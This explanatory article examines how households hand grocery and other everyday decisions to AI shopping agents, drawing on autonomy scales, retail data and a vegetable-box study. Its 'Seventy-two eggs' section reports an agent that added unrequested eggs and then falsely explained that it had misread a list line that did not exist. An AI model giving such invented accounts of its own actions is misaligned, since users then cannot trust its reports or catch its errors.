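# Delegating everyday household decisions to autonomous agents: what people hand over and what they keep

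## What does it mean to delegate a household decision?

Delegating a household decision means letting someone or something else make a choice that a member of the household would otherwise make, such as what to cook on Thursday, which washing powder to buy or which company should supply the electricity. People have long left such decisions to relatives, shops and, in richer homes, staff. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also tried to write software that could make them. Agents built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can now shop online for their users.

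Researchers do not quite agree on what a person transfers when delegating a task. *Learning from the Veg Box* (Verame, Costanza and colleagues, 2018), a study of households that let a farm choose their vegetables, defines delegation as transferring the responsibility for performing a task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which covers delegation that goes wrong, defines it as transferring the authority to carry the task out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes authority, responsibility and accountability in its definition, along with clear roles and boundaries. The difference matters at home because a family can hand over the work of deciding, and the power to act on the decision, while still bearing most of the consequences. If software orders twelve litres of milk instead of two, the household still has to find room in the fridge and probably still has to pay.

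### Agents, recommenders and rules

A shopping app that lists milk under a heading like "Did you forget?" is making a recommendation, and the customer still has to tap a button to buy it. A standing order for two litres every Monday buys milk automatically, even when the family is on holiday. An agent works out whether the house needs milk, perhaps from past orders or a message that everyone is away until Sunday, and buys it only if needed.

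In the doctoral thesis *Helping Users Adopt and Delegate Agency to Autonomous Agents in Everyday Life*, Verame (2018) calls software that only suggests what to buy a recommender, and software that can also make the purchase an agent. The line between agents and ordinary automation is less clear. Verame looks for initiative, meaning that the software can start an action without a person's intervention, and for the ability to do its job better by interacting with users or other agents. By that test, a program that turns scanned pages into text may count as an agent if it learns from its user's corrections.

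A standing order with enough conditions (skip August, double it at Christmas) starts to look like an agent too, and it would be hard to say which condition makes it one. A more practical test is who has to notice that circumstances have changed, which with a fixed rule is always a person.

### One weekly food shop

Suppose a family does one large online grocery shop a week. Someone has to notice what has run out or is running low, then plan meals around who is home each evening, what the children will eat and what needs using up. Someone has to match each ingredient to a product, such as a particular brand and size of yoghurt at a particular price. The family usually chooses the shop and delivery slot at the same time, because the cheaper shop may have nothing free before Thursday. Someone has to pay for the order and, if an item is out of stock on the day, accept the substitute or send it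 back. After the delivery, someone still has to put the food away and turn it into meals over the week.

A household can hand any of these steps to another party and keep the rest. Households already do this with services that involve no AI. A takeaway does the cooking, as Verame points out. A vegetable box scheme chooses the vegetables and leaves the household to plan meals around them. A recipe box company plans a few set meals and measures out the ingredients, but someone at home still cooks them. A supermarket worker who swaps one brand for another also makes a decision for the customer, though few customers would think of it as delegation.

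The steps depend on each other, and whoever controls an early one narrows the later ones. Tanya, a participant in *Learning from the Veg Box*, would check the farm's list of coming vegetables against her menu for the week and then buy whatever else the family needed. Because the farm chose the vegetables in the box, she had to fit the rest of her shopping around them.

### The thinking behind the shop

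Much of this work is invisible to observers. Daminger (2019), in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, interviewed 70 members of 35 couples and argued that sociologists should treat the thinking involved in running a home as a distinct dimension of housework. For 24 hours, participants also logged every decision they made outside work. When Daminger sorted the hundreds of examples, four activities recurred: anticipating a need, identifying options for meeting it, deciding among the options and monitoring the result.

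*How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters*, Daminger's account of the research for general readers in Behavioral Scientist, describes how Chelsea dealt with a toddler who was waking earlier each morning. She noticed she was getting less and less sleep (anticipation). She asked other parents for advice and compared clocks that turn green when a child may get up (identification), bought one she could program from her phone (decision), and watched whether her son stayed in bed (monitoring).

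In the weekly shop, keeping an eye on the pantry is anticipation, an example that the Council on Contemporary Families' *Managing the Household is a Stressor for Mothers But Not Fathers* also uses. Comparing yoghurts is identification, picking one is the decision, and seeing whether anybody eats it is monitoring. But a single step, such as arranging the delivery, can involve all four stages. Someone has to remember that slots go quickly before a holiday, look at what is left, take one, and check on the day that the van is coming.

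Software can take over a single stage. A recommender does part of the identifying. A timely reminder does some of the anticipating, and Daminger proposes reminders for that purpose in the Behavioral Scientist article. Anticipation may be the stage people most want to hand over, because it happens inside one person's head, is hard to schedule, and interrupts paid work and leisure, whereas a major decision can often wait for a convenient evening. If an agent compares prices well but has to be told that the rice has run out, a person still has to do the anticipating.

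Whether an agent lightens the load depends on whether "load" means workload or cognitive load. Workload is the total effort a task demands, including physical effort such as carrying groceries home. Cognitive load is the part of that effort that requires attention and memory. Home delivery reduces workload but does little to reduce cognitive load, because somebody still has to think of everything on the list. An agent also adds supervision work, which includes instructing it, checking what it did and correcting its mistakes. Verame, reviewing earlier studies, found that people who do not understand how well an agent works tend either to give up on it or to watch it constantly.

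### How much the agent may do alone

Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015), in *Tariff Agent*, built software that picks a household's electricity tariff and gave its users three settings. In the suggestion-only setting, the software texts the user a proposed change and waits for the reply "Yes". In the semi-autonomous setting, it makes the change and reports it by text, and an unhappy user can choose again on the website. In the fully autonomous setting, it makes the change without notifying the user. These settings carry over easily to groceries, where an agent could ask before ordering milk, order it and tell the user, or order it without notice.

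With the suggestion-only setting, the user consents each time. With the semi-autonomous and fully autonomous settings, the user consents in advance, and the two differ in what the user is told afterwards. That difference can be smaller than it sounds. In their first trial, Alan and colleagues sent every household a daily text with the previous day's tariff and its cost, whatever the setting, so nobody would have gone long without knowing which tariff they had been on.

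Flexible autonomy means that the user can move between these levels at any time. A family might start with suggestions only, let the agent buy staples on its own after a month, and restrict it again when a guest with a nut allergy comes to stay. Alan and colleagues also use the term for giving the software better information, as when someone who plans to do the laundry corrects its forecast of tomorrow's electricity use.

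A longer and older scale lies behind such schemes. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles, at a time when a machine that could do the whole job unaided was out of reach. They set out ten levels of automation, which most readers know from a condensed version that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint:

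| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
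| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Recommenders fall at levels 2 to 4. The tariff software's suggestion-only setting corresponds to level 5 and its semi-autonomous setting to level 7. Its fully autonomous setting is closer to level 8 than to level 10, because users could look up its record on a web page and change the setting at any time. A grocery order that goes through at nine tonight unless someone objects would be at level 6.

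Johnson and colleagues think designers have relied far too heavily on this scale, and two of their complaints apply to shopping. The first is that Sheridan and Verplank wrote it for "a single elemental decisive step", while a weekly shop contains dozens. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The driverless cars in a 2007 robot race could find their way round the course, but they could not have done the grocery shopping. The second complaint is that the order of the levels is doubtful. An agent that shows three yoghurts out of eighty and lets the user choose scores only a 3, yet it has ruled out seventy-seven that the user may never hear about. It makes more sense to state the level for each step than for "the shopping" as a whole. For example, the agent might buy rice without asking, propose the meat, and leave Saturday's dinner entirely to the user.

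Shneiderman (2020) rejects the ladder's other implication, that more automation means less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. For example, an agent could assemble and place an entire order while the household controls the budget, the list of banned ingredients and a cancel button. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent operates at a low level if it has to consult its user before each action. Even a limited agent can work unattended if the job is simple and well defined.

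### Who stands where

Delegating a household decision involves a user, an agent and a service provider, such as a shop, farm, delivery firm or energy supplier. The user gives the agent information (tastes, allergies, a budget, who is home) and some authority, perhaps to fill a basket or to pay. The provider gives the agent information about prices, stock and delivery times. The agent sends orders to the provider and proposals, confirmations or receipts to the user. The provider may also run the agent.

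A person can delegate part of a household decision and keep the rest. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of American adults, treats delegation as a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Someone who lets software fill a shopping basket but places the order personally has delegated execution and kept authority.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes terms for an agent that works through the user's own account with a provider. The user can withdraw permission at any time. The agent may do only what the user has authorised and the account already allows. The account holder remains the contracting party, and the agent is treated as their representative, not as a new customer. This right is only a proposal, and a shop may disagree with it, but its terms fit the ordinary understanding of sending someone out with a list and a bank card.

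### From interface agents to language models

The idea of handing such errands to software took shape in the 1990s. In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 Scientific American article, Maes observed that computers of the time did nothing until a person issued a command by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, which designers call direct manipulation. Maes argued that this would have to give way to delegation if untrained people were to cope with future computers. Maes expected some agents to have the authority to shop online, and asked whether users should be responsible for what their agents do.

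Most commercial agents of the day only followed rules that their owners had written, such as forwarding every email containing the word "meeting" to an assistant, and Maes conceded that they could barely be called agents. Research prototypes did more. Middleton's *Interface agents*, a survey of the field from about 2001, described Kasbah, a marketplace where each user programmed an agent with a buying profile and the agent then negotiated purchases and sales. Users liked it but wanted the bargaining to be more human-like. Other systems tried to learn from users' behavior. One of them, Open Sesame!, observed what people did at their computers and offered to automate whatever they repeated. Users followed only 2 of its 129 suggestions, largely because patterns it learned in one situation did not hold in the next.

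As late as 2018, Verame could find no study of how people use autonomous agents in domestic food practices.

Language models changed how people can instruct agents. The owner of a 1990s agent had to write rules, fill in a profile, or wait while the software learned. *Babysitting AI Agents* describes current agents as accepting vague and incomplete requests in ordinary language and acting on them, where a chatbot would only answer. A user can say "Get us through the week for under £90, and no mushrooms" and leave the agent to choose the brands, quantities, shop and delivery slot.

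## How do AI agents buy groceries, and how much are they used?

As of late 2026, a shopper can type a request like that one, or photograph the list on the fridge, and get a full basket in seconds. The grocery companies' own assistants generally stop there, leaving the customer to check the basket and pay. Some general-purpose agents can also pay, but few shoppers let them. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, while agents placed about one order in 6,150.

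### From a request to a full basket

Instacart, an American firm that delivers groceries from other companies' shops, began rolling out an AI assistant to millions of US customers in June 2026. The customer chooses a store, opens a chat and asks for something like "easy weeknight dinners for four", or uploads a photo of a handwritten list. Adams, Instacart's vice president of product, writes in *From idea to your cart in seconds* that the assistant fills the basket using the store's live stock data and the household's past orders and stated preferences.

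How much the agent decides depends on what the customer gives it. If the customer provides a list, somebody at home has already noticed what is running out and planned the meals, so the agent only has to match each item to a product. If the customer asks for "dinners for four", the agent also picks the recipes, which largely determine the ingredients. In both cases, the customer chooses the store before the chat begins, so the agent can look for cheaper pasta there but not at other stores.

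Matching a shopping list to products takes judgement, because an entry such as "eggs" doesn't specify the brand, size or number. Past orders are a sensible guide, and Adams gives the example of an assistant that offers vegetarian dinners, unprompted, to a household that cooks that way. If the household's diet changes, for instance because a teenager starts eating meat again, somebody has to tell the assistant.

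The product data can also be wrong. Instacart warns in its help pages that prices in the chat may be estimates that leave out taxes, fees or promotions, so groceries for a barbecue that come to $98 in the chat may cost more than $100 at the checkout. The same pages tell customers to treat what the assistant says about ingredients and allergens as reference only and to read the packaging, so the parent of a child with a nut allergy still has to check every label.

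An order may need substitutions at two points. If a preferred item is out of stock while the assistant is filling the basket, the assistant offers alternatives and the customer can pick one. But grocery stock changes by the hour, so the worker collecting the order may still find that an item has run out. The worker or the customer then usually chooses the substitute, much as they did before there were assistants.

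### Approval, payment and delivery

Adams says that Instacart's assistant finalises nothing without an explicit action from the customer, who reviews every decision before checkout. This is how the assistant is designed to work, but customers may not read every item in a long order.

Meta's Muse, a general personal agent introduced in September 2026, goes one step further and completes the purchase. According to *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026), from the Japanese payments news site FinWave Japan, Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payment company Stripe. The user approves each purchase in the chat, so Muse is still a suggestion-only agent at the payment step. Link then pays directly at any of more than a million businesses, or issues a virtual card for a shop that does not support it. The design keeps the user's card details from the agent.

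OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the personal agent Dots, has moved towards letting customers consent to purchases in advance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that in November the company unveiled a "Wallet" that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. A household could in principle allow $150 a week for food and stop approving individual orders. The limit would cap how much a mistake could cost, but wouldn't prevent one.

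Agents check out either through a commerce protocol or through the shop's ordinary web pages, a distinction drawn in Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that screens online orders for fraud. ChatGPT and Google's agent use a protocol, which lets the shop's checkout software take the order directly from the agent. Muse and xAI's Grok browse the site, add items to the basket and fill in the forms as a person would. A protocol works only where the shop supports it. Browsing can work almost anywhere, but the shop's security rules may block the agent at checkout because it closely resembles the automated traffic that shops try to keep out.

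For now, agents place most of their orders on Forter's network through web pages. That share rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026, to 80% by the week of November 23. Muse arrived between those two weeks.

Someone in the household still has to take the delivery in, check it, put it away and report anything missing or squashed. Refunds are harder to get when the agent made the mistake. A shop owes the customer something if it sends soured milk, but if it sends exactly what the agent ordered, the customer has to rely on the shop's goodwill or its returns policy, which may not be generous for fresh food.

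### Which agents stop at the basket

| Kind of agent | Examples | What it does | Who completes the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery firm's assistant | Instacart, Uber Eats | Fills a basket from a request or a photo | The customer |
| Personal agent using the shop's web pages | Muse, Grok | Fills the basket and the payment forms | The agent (Muse asks for approval first) |
| Personal agent using a protocol | ChatGPT, Google | Sends the order to the shop's checkout software | The agent |
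| Subscription | Coffee every month | Repeats a fixed order | The shop, on schedule |

Uber Eats launched its version in February 2026. It turns typed requests, handwritten notes or screenshots of recipes into baskets ready for checkout, according to Axios' *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026). Smaller grocers can offer a similar assistant without building one, because Instacart supplies its own to other companies' websites under their names. Food Bazaar, Heritage Grocers Group and Woodman's already use it, and ALDI's American stores are due to follow. Grocery assistants can also carry advertising, as EMARKETER's *Grocers race to release AI assistants* (2026) points out.

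Sparky is a shopping assistant in Walmart's app. Digiday's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others* describes it as a tool for finding items, summarising reviews and preparing for occasions. That makes it closer to an adviser than a buyer, at least as Walmart first presented it. Amazon also has a shopping assistant.

Automatic reordering is much older than AI shopping agents and in one respect more autonomous, since a coffee subscription renews every month without anyone approving each order. But someone has to cancel it when the household no longer wants coffee.

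The boundaries between these kinds are already blurring, so an assistant's brand is becoming a poor guide to which company is choosing the groceries. Walmart's partnership with Google lets people find and buy its goods through the Gemini assistant. Target's customers can describe an occasion to ChatGPT and buy the suggested products in a single checkout. Instacart offers its grocery service inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

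### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026 Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, gave an AI agent a photo of his shopping list and ended up with 72 eggs. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) recounts the exchange that followed, which Smith posted online. The agent had put four cartons of eighteen in the basket and, when asked why, said it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, and Smith pointed out that his list had no such line.

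The agent added eggs that nobody had requested, in a quantity that few households could use. Neither mistake caused an error later in the process. The eggs were a real product from a real brand, the shop had them in stock, the payment went through and the delivery matched the order.

Smith's agent was the cautious kind that stops and waits for a person, so he checked out the basket himself, but he still missed the eggs, which weren't on his list. This may be because people tend to check that a basket contains what they wanted, which doesn't reveal items they never asked for. To catch the eggs, Smith would have had to check every product in the basket against his list, which is close to doing the shop again. Software could easily do that comparison and flag any product that isn't on the list or any quantity far above the household's usual order.

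The agent's explanation, "I misread your list", was plausible enough that someone who had already thrown the list away would probably have believed it. But an explanation an agent gives afterward may be a guess at what went wrong. A record made while the agent was choosing, such as "eggs, four cartons, from line 6 of the photo", would be more useful. Here it would have exposed the problem at once, because no such line existed.

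This is a single order that became news because it was funny. Smith called it the first real-world consequence of an AI hallucination he had experienced, so it seems to have been unusual even for him. Estimating how often such errors happen requires counting the successes as well as the failures.

### How often agents get it wrong

In autumn 2026, Visa counted how often 22 personal AI agents succeeded at shopping for goods other than groceries. Each agent made fifteen trips to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that met the shopper's needs. That leaves roughly 140 failures in 330 trips, even though a suitable suggestion counted as a success. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask necessary questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

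The 57% figure doesn't carry over to groceries. A laptop has dozens of specifications that matter, and a household buys one every few years, so the agent has little history to go on. It has plenty of evidence about which milk a family drinks, and buying the wrong carton is a smaller problem than buying the wrong laptop.

A weekly shop gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it gets each item right 98% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance of getting all the items right in a basket of forty is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so more than half of all baskets would contain a mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends on the mistakes, since a missing ingredient for tonight's dinner matters much more than the wrong brand of crisps.

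Grocery companies probably have the data to calculate a real error rate. Adams writes that Instacart learns from what customers accept, refine and reject, but gives no figures. Such figures would still leave out mistakes that customers accepted, such as the eggs.

### How many people use them

Figures on "AI shopping" mix at least three activities: asking for advice, letting an agent fill a basket and letting it pay. Asking for advice is already common. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most people who take the advice check it before buying, particularly for costly or health-related purchases.

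Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) is based on tracked visits to American retail sites rather than survey answers. On Cyber Monday, November 30, visits from AI services were up 91% on a year earlier and nearly fifteen times their level two years before. Adobe counts a visit when somebody clicks a link in an AI service and lands on a shop's site. The person may then do the rest of the shopping by hand, so the figures measure the use of AI for shopping advice. They also cover all kinds of goods, not only food.

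The growth is from a low base. Wahba also cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain of data from the web-tracking firm Similarweb, which found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. This figure and the 54% can both be true because they measure different things. A survey counts someone who asked a chatbot about vacuum cleaners once, while a traffic count includes every visit that person makes to a shop's site all year. The share attributed to AI assistants also excludes visits by people who read a chatbot's advice and then go to the shop's site on their own.

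Letting an agent fill a grocery basket is much less common, and harder to count. In a Harris poll of 2,059 American adults, conducted for Instacart in early June 2026, 8% said they used AI for meal planning or grocery shopping. That group includes people who only wanted a recipe, so the share who let AI fill a basket was presumably smaller. The poll came before the wide release of Instacart's assistant, and the number may well have grown since. Instacart says its assistant is available to "millions", which includes everyone who could open it, whether or not they do.

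On a call with analysts on November 19, Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, said that American use of Sparky had more than doubled in a year. Without a starting number, we can't tell how many people use it, and using Sparky can mean only asking it a question. The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, in *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026), reports that Walmart has also recently launched Sparky in Mexico, in Canada and at its Sam's Club warehouse stores in the United States.

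Very few people let an agent pay. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, made the same point in September, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025, so the agents' orders equalled about one dollar in 2,000 of that earlier total.

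This fits reasonably well with Manic's one order in 6,150. On Forter's network, the average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase. If that ratio holds generally, one order in 6,150 is around one dollar in 2,800. The figures may not cover the same shops, but they point to a share well below 0.1 per cent.

Stripe's total also leaves out agents that pay some other way. Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* in October that Link powered about 200 agents, including Muse, Grok's agent and a startup's agent called Instinct, but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet use it for agents' purchases. ChatGPT accounted for 18% of agents' orders on Forter's network in the week to November 29, behind Muse with 53% and Grok with 19%. The true total is therefore probably higher than $20 million, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

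Agent orders appear to be growing quickly. Forter counted 197 times as many over the Thanksgiving weekend as in the 2025 peak season, and sixteen times as many at the end of November as in early September. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called this "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who try it seem to come back. Brian Stempeck of Evertune, a startup that tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth disappointing. Both can be right, because orders can grow 197-fold in a year and still be few if they started near zero.

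Little of this spending may be on food. Forter puts agents' average order at $509 for travel and $119 for food delivery, so agents do buy meals or groceries, but these averages don't show how often. A household that uses an agent for small weekly grocery orders would add little to the spending figures. Black Friday week is also a poor time to measure grocery buying, because people are shopping for goods such as televisions.

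### Bigger baskets

Retailers have more readily published how much their assistants' users spend. In early 2026 Furner said customers who use Sparky spent about 35% more per order than those who do not. By November the figure was 40%. Instacart says orders placed with its assistant are larger, on average, than its typical order of $113, but does not say by how much.

News outlets reported these comparisons as cause and effect. In *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*, Best (2026) also says the agent led to the increase. PYMNTS (2026) uses "drives" in its headline too, *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders*. But neither Walmart nor Instacart has shown that the same customers would have bought less without the assistant.

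But customers choose whether to use an assistant, and for which shop. A household might do one $160 weekly shop and two $40 top-ups, for an average order of $80. It might use an assistant for the weekly shop, which has a long list, but not for the top-ups, since few people open a chat to buy milk. Its assistant orders would then be twice its average order, even though it still spends $240 a week.

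Instacart compares orders, so this objection applies to it. It also compares assistant orders placed up to June 12 with the average for the first three months of the year, so part of the gap could be seasonal. Walmart compares people instead, but Sparky's users may have larger families, more money or more patience for trying things in an app. Similarly, Black Friday shoppers who used AI for all or most of their purchases started with bigger budgets, expecting to spend 46% more than average, according to PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026). Adobe's finding that visitors from AI services were 72% more likely to buy has the same weakness, since someone who clicks through from a chatbot has often already decided what they want.

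The assistants may still have some effect. Furner's explanation is that Sparky helps customers find more of what they want, and an assistant that turns "taco night" into a list of ingredients could easily lead a customer to buy a jar of salsa they would have forgotten. There is also weak evidence that selection doesn't explain the whole gap. If the first users were simply Walmart's biggest spenders, the gap should have shrunk as more ordinary customers joined them, but it grew while use more than doubled. The evidence is weak because Sparky gained features over the same months and the newcomers may have been doing bigger shops.

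Wahba cites a stronger claim by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in incremental sales last year. "Incremental" means sales that Amazon would not otherwise have made, so the figure's accuracy depends on an estimate of what people would have bought anyway. A retailer could get a much better estimate by offering the assistant to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' total spending over a few months, including customers who never open it.

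## What happens when someone else chooses the vegetables?

Sales figures record what people buy through an assistant, but not what they do with the food at home. *Learning from the Veg Box* is one of the few studies to look closely at this, although it involved no AI. Verame, Costanza and colleagues followed eleven British households for two weeks as they cooked, shared and sometimes threw away fruit and vegetables that a farm had chosen for them. The researchers used the farm as a stand-in for software that might one day do the choosing.

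### Why a vegetable box

Most earlier studies of autonomous systems in the home put research prototypes into people's houses. Verame and colleagues wanted to study a service that people already paid for and had time to get used to. They also wanted one whose decisions were hard to predict, because they expected that software would also make some odd choices, either from too little data or from conflicting demands by users, suppliers and delivery firms.

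A vegetable box meets both requirements. The customer picks a size, and the farm fills the box with what it has grown and what it has bought from other farms. Customers can't easily see how the farm decides what to buy and from where. The researchers compare the box with a smart thermostat, which can only turn the heating up or down. Anyone who dislikes the result can quickly change it, but a box of unfamiliar vegetables is harder to deal with when there is a family to feed. The researchers ruled out recipe boxes, which contain everything the dish needs and so have little effect on the rest of the household's shopping.

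Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues (2024) describe the study as a breaching experiment, a method that *Design Fiction as Breaching Experiment* traces to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. People rely on countless expectations to get through the day but have little to say about them when asked, so Garfinkel had his students break an expectation and note how people reacted. In one exercise, students insisted that friends explain ordinary remarks. When a woman mentioned to a student in her car pool that she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She replied, with some hostility, that "a flat tyre is a flat tyre" and that it was a crazy question. Twenty-three students reported twenty-five such stories. The anger pointed to an unstated rule that listeners should fill in what a speaker leaves out.

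Most households keep their food supply predictable. The vegetable box makes part of it unpredictable, so a researcher can watch how people still get dinner on the table. Despite the name, this kind of experiment involves no laboratory or controlled conditions. The box is a much gentler breach than Garfinkel's. His subjects had no idea what was coming, whereas everyone here had either bought a box already or was interested in trying one. The study is therefore good evidence of how people adapt when they are willing to take a box, but poor evidence of how many would be willing.

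### Eleven households, fourteen days

A community farm in Sutton, London, helped recruit participants through its mailing list and social media. Five of the eleven already subscribed to a vegetable box, one of them from a different company. The researchers signed up the other six, choosing each box to suit the household's size and whether it wanted fruit or potatoes. A small box held six or seven items and the largest nine or ten. The farm published the contents two or three days ahead.

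After a first interview, participants spent 14 days sending photos over WhatsApp whenever they used something from the box, threw something out or ate a meal without it. A second interview, which lasted up to 56 minutes, went over how they had decided what to make. Seven of the eleven managed to report every day. In the thesis version of the study, Verame breaks the diary down by group:

| Diary reports | Five subscribers | Six newcomers | Total |
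|---|---|---|---|
| Meals with items from the box | 72 | 71 | 143 |
| Items eaten raw as a snack | 6 | 41 | 47 |
| Items thrown away or given away | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Items hard to identify | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Box not used, for example when eating out | 29 | 19 | 48 |

The published paper has 13 reports of food thrown away and the thesis has 15, presumably because the thesis includes food that people gave to someone else.

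The 143 meals average 13 per household, or nearly one a day, so people were using the boxes. The waste figures are harder to interpret because they count reports, and a report might cover half a courgette or a whole bag. Subscribers sent 12 of the 15 reports, even though they had the most practice. The newcomers may have made a special effort during the fortnight because researchers were watching, or one subscriber may have wasted more than usual, since a single household can produce a gap like that in groups this small. The researchers used the diary mainly to prompt discussion in the second interview, and their conclusions come from what people told them.

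### Reasons to let the farm choose

Every participant had a reason for giving up the choice of vegetables, which the researchers call a warrant, and many had more than one. Tanya liked the farm's ethics and the idea of local people growing the food. Daphne, a physiotherapist with three children, thought it was a shame that supermarkets sell everything all year round, because it means nobody cooks with the seasons. Andrea thought the cucumbers and marrows tasted better because they were grown nearby. Some participants valued the peace of mind of always having fresh vegetables in the house. Ines, a nanny, called the box "very cheap" because it came to her door and she had no bags to carry.

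Surprise was another reason to let someone else choose, and probably the finding a designer of shopping software would be least likely to guess. Sofia, who is not from Britain, tried kohlrabi for the first time. Liam liked the randomness. Daphne had stopped her regular food deliveries because she was in a rut, and she enjoyed the challenge of using up whatever came. Emily had recently become vegan and wanted the box to "force" her to eat vegetables she would never buy.

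Some of these reasons are for buying from the farm, and others are for letting someone else choose. Tanya's and Andrea's are of the first kind, since both could still have had their local vegetables if the farm had let them tick the items they wanted. In an earlier survey that the researchers cite, English box customers cared most about how far their food had travelled and French ones about its quality, and neither concern requires someone else to choose. Wanting to be surprised does require it, as does Emily's wish to be pushed. Interviews with this farm's customers can't show how much each kind of reason mattered, because anyone who wanted the vegetables had to accept the farm's selection.

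Ines's praise for the price should carry even less weight because the researchers gave her and the other newcomers their boxes free, with home delivery. Most of the paying subscribers fetched their boxes from a collection point to save the delivery fee, and found it inconvenient. Tanya, who paid, compared the box unfavourably with her local Co-op, which sold three kinds of very good vegetables each week for 69p apiece. She also thought the box led to too much waste. Towards the end of the study, the farm introduced a small fee for collecting boxes anywhere except at the farm, and she cancelled.

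A person's reason for delegating can also lapse even though the service hasn't changed. Andrea noticed that the bananas in her box came from Peru, which she thought made them no different from bananas bought anywhere else. If an agent fills the basket correctly but doesn't show where the food came from, someone who cares about local food can't tell whether they are getting it. The researchers suggest showing users information such as origin, price and savings so that they can keep checking whether the arrangement suits them.

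### Making dinner out of it

Every household bought other food to go with the box. Some bought only staples, while others, like Tanya with her weekly menu, bought ingredients for meals that would use the coming vegetables. Households also changed what they cooked. Daphne's husband was not keen on courgettes until she used a kitchen gadget to cut them into ribbons, which the family could eat instead of spaghetti. One participant turned nasturtium flowers into spicy pakora. Liam began adding vegetables to his usual tuna pasta and was surprised at how nice it was. Emily hid the taste of anything she really disliked by putting it in soup.

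The researchers argue that delegation lasts only if it leads to some good discoveries, and that people who merely hide the vegetables in soup are likely to give it up. This is plausible, but their cases don't establish it. Emily was a paying subscriber even though she hid vegetables in soup, and the person who cancelled did so over a fee.

People had this much room to improvise because they had handed over so little:

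| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which fruit and vegetables to send | The farm |
| Size of box, with or without fruit and potatoes | The customer (for newcomers, the researchers, following their preferences) |
| How often it comes, from weekly to monthly | The customer (again, the researchers for newcomers) |
| What never to send again | The customer, by asking the farm |
| What else to buy | The customer |
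| What to cook, and for whom | The customer |
| Whether to carry on | The customer |

Only one person used the veto. Tanya, who says she will eat anything fresh, once received some "really awful" green tomatoes and told the farm never to send them again. Zoe described a milder version, asking for no potatoes in weeks when she already had plenty and taking whatever came in their place. The farm did not advertise the veto and granted it case by case, so its rare use doesn't show that people who delegate seldom want one. People might use a veto much more in a shopping app with a visible "never buy this" button.

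### When a surprise becomes a chore

Andrea wanted the vegetable box to inspire her, but she also wanted to know what she was going to get. Whatever came, she would still have to buy the other ingredients, and "modern life gets in the way". Her brother's HelloFresh subscription, which supplied a recipe and everything needed to make it, had started to look attractive.

Others had equally mixed feelings. Daphne enjoyed the challenge, but she did her shopping at the beginning of the week and her box arrived towards the end. Liam liked the randomness, but he was often in a rush and thought he would waste less food by buying ready-made things from Marks and Spencer and putting up with the packaging.

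Whether a surprise was welcome seems to have depended more on the week than on the person. Someone with a free evening and a few staples in the cupboard may enjoy an unfamiliar vegetable, but the same person, home late with the week's shopping already done, has to find a recipe, a missing ingredient and half an hour. All six newcomers said that the timing of deliveries would make it difficult to commit to a regular subscription. Counting Tanya, who cancelled, seven of the eleven participants had either left or doubted that they could stay, even though participants mostly liked not knowing what was coming.

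It also matters that these surprises were small. They were limited to the contents of a box that cost roughly £20, and anyone who read the farm's list knew about them two or three days ahead. The cause was obvious too, since everybody understands why a farm has too many courgettes in August. The researchers suggest that users may tolerate unpredictability, at least where they understand and accept the reason for it.

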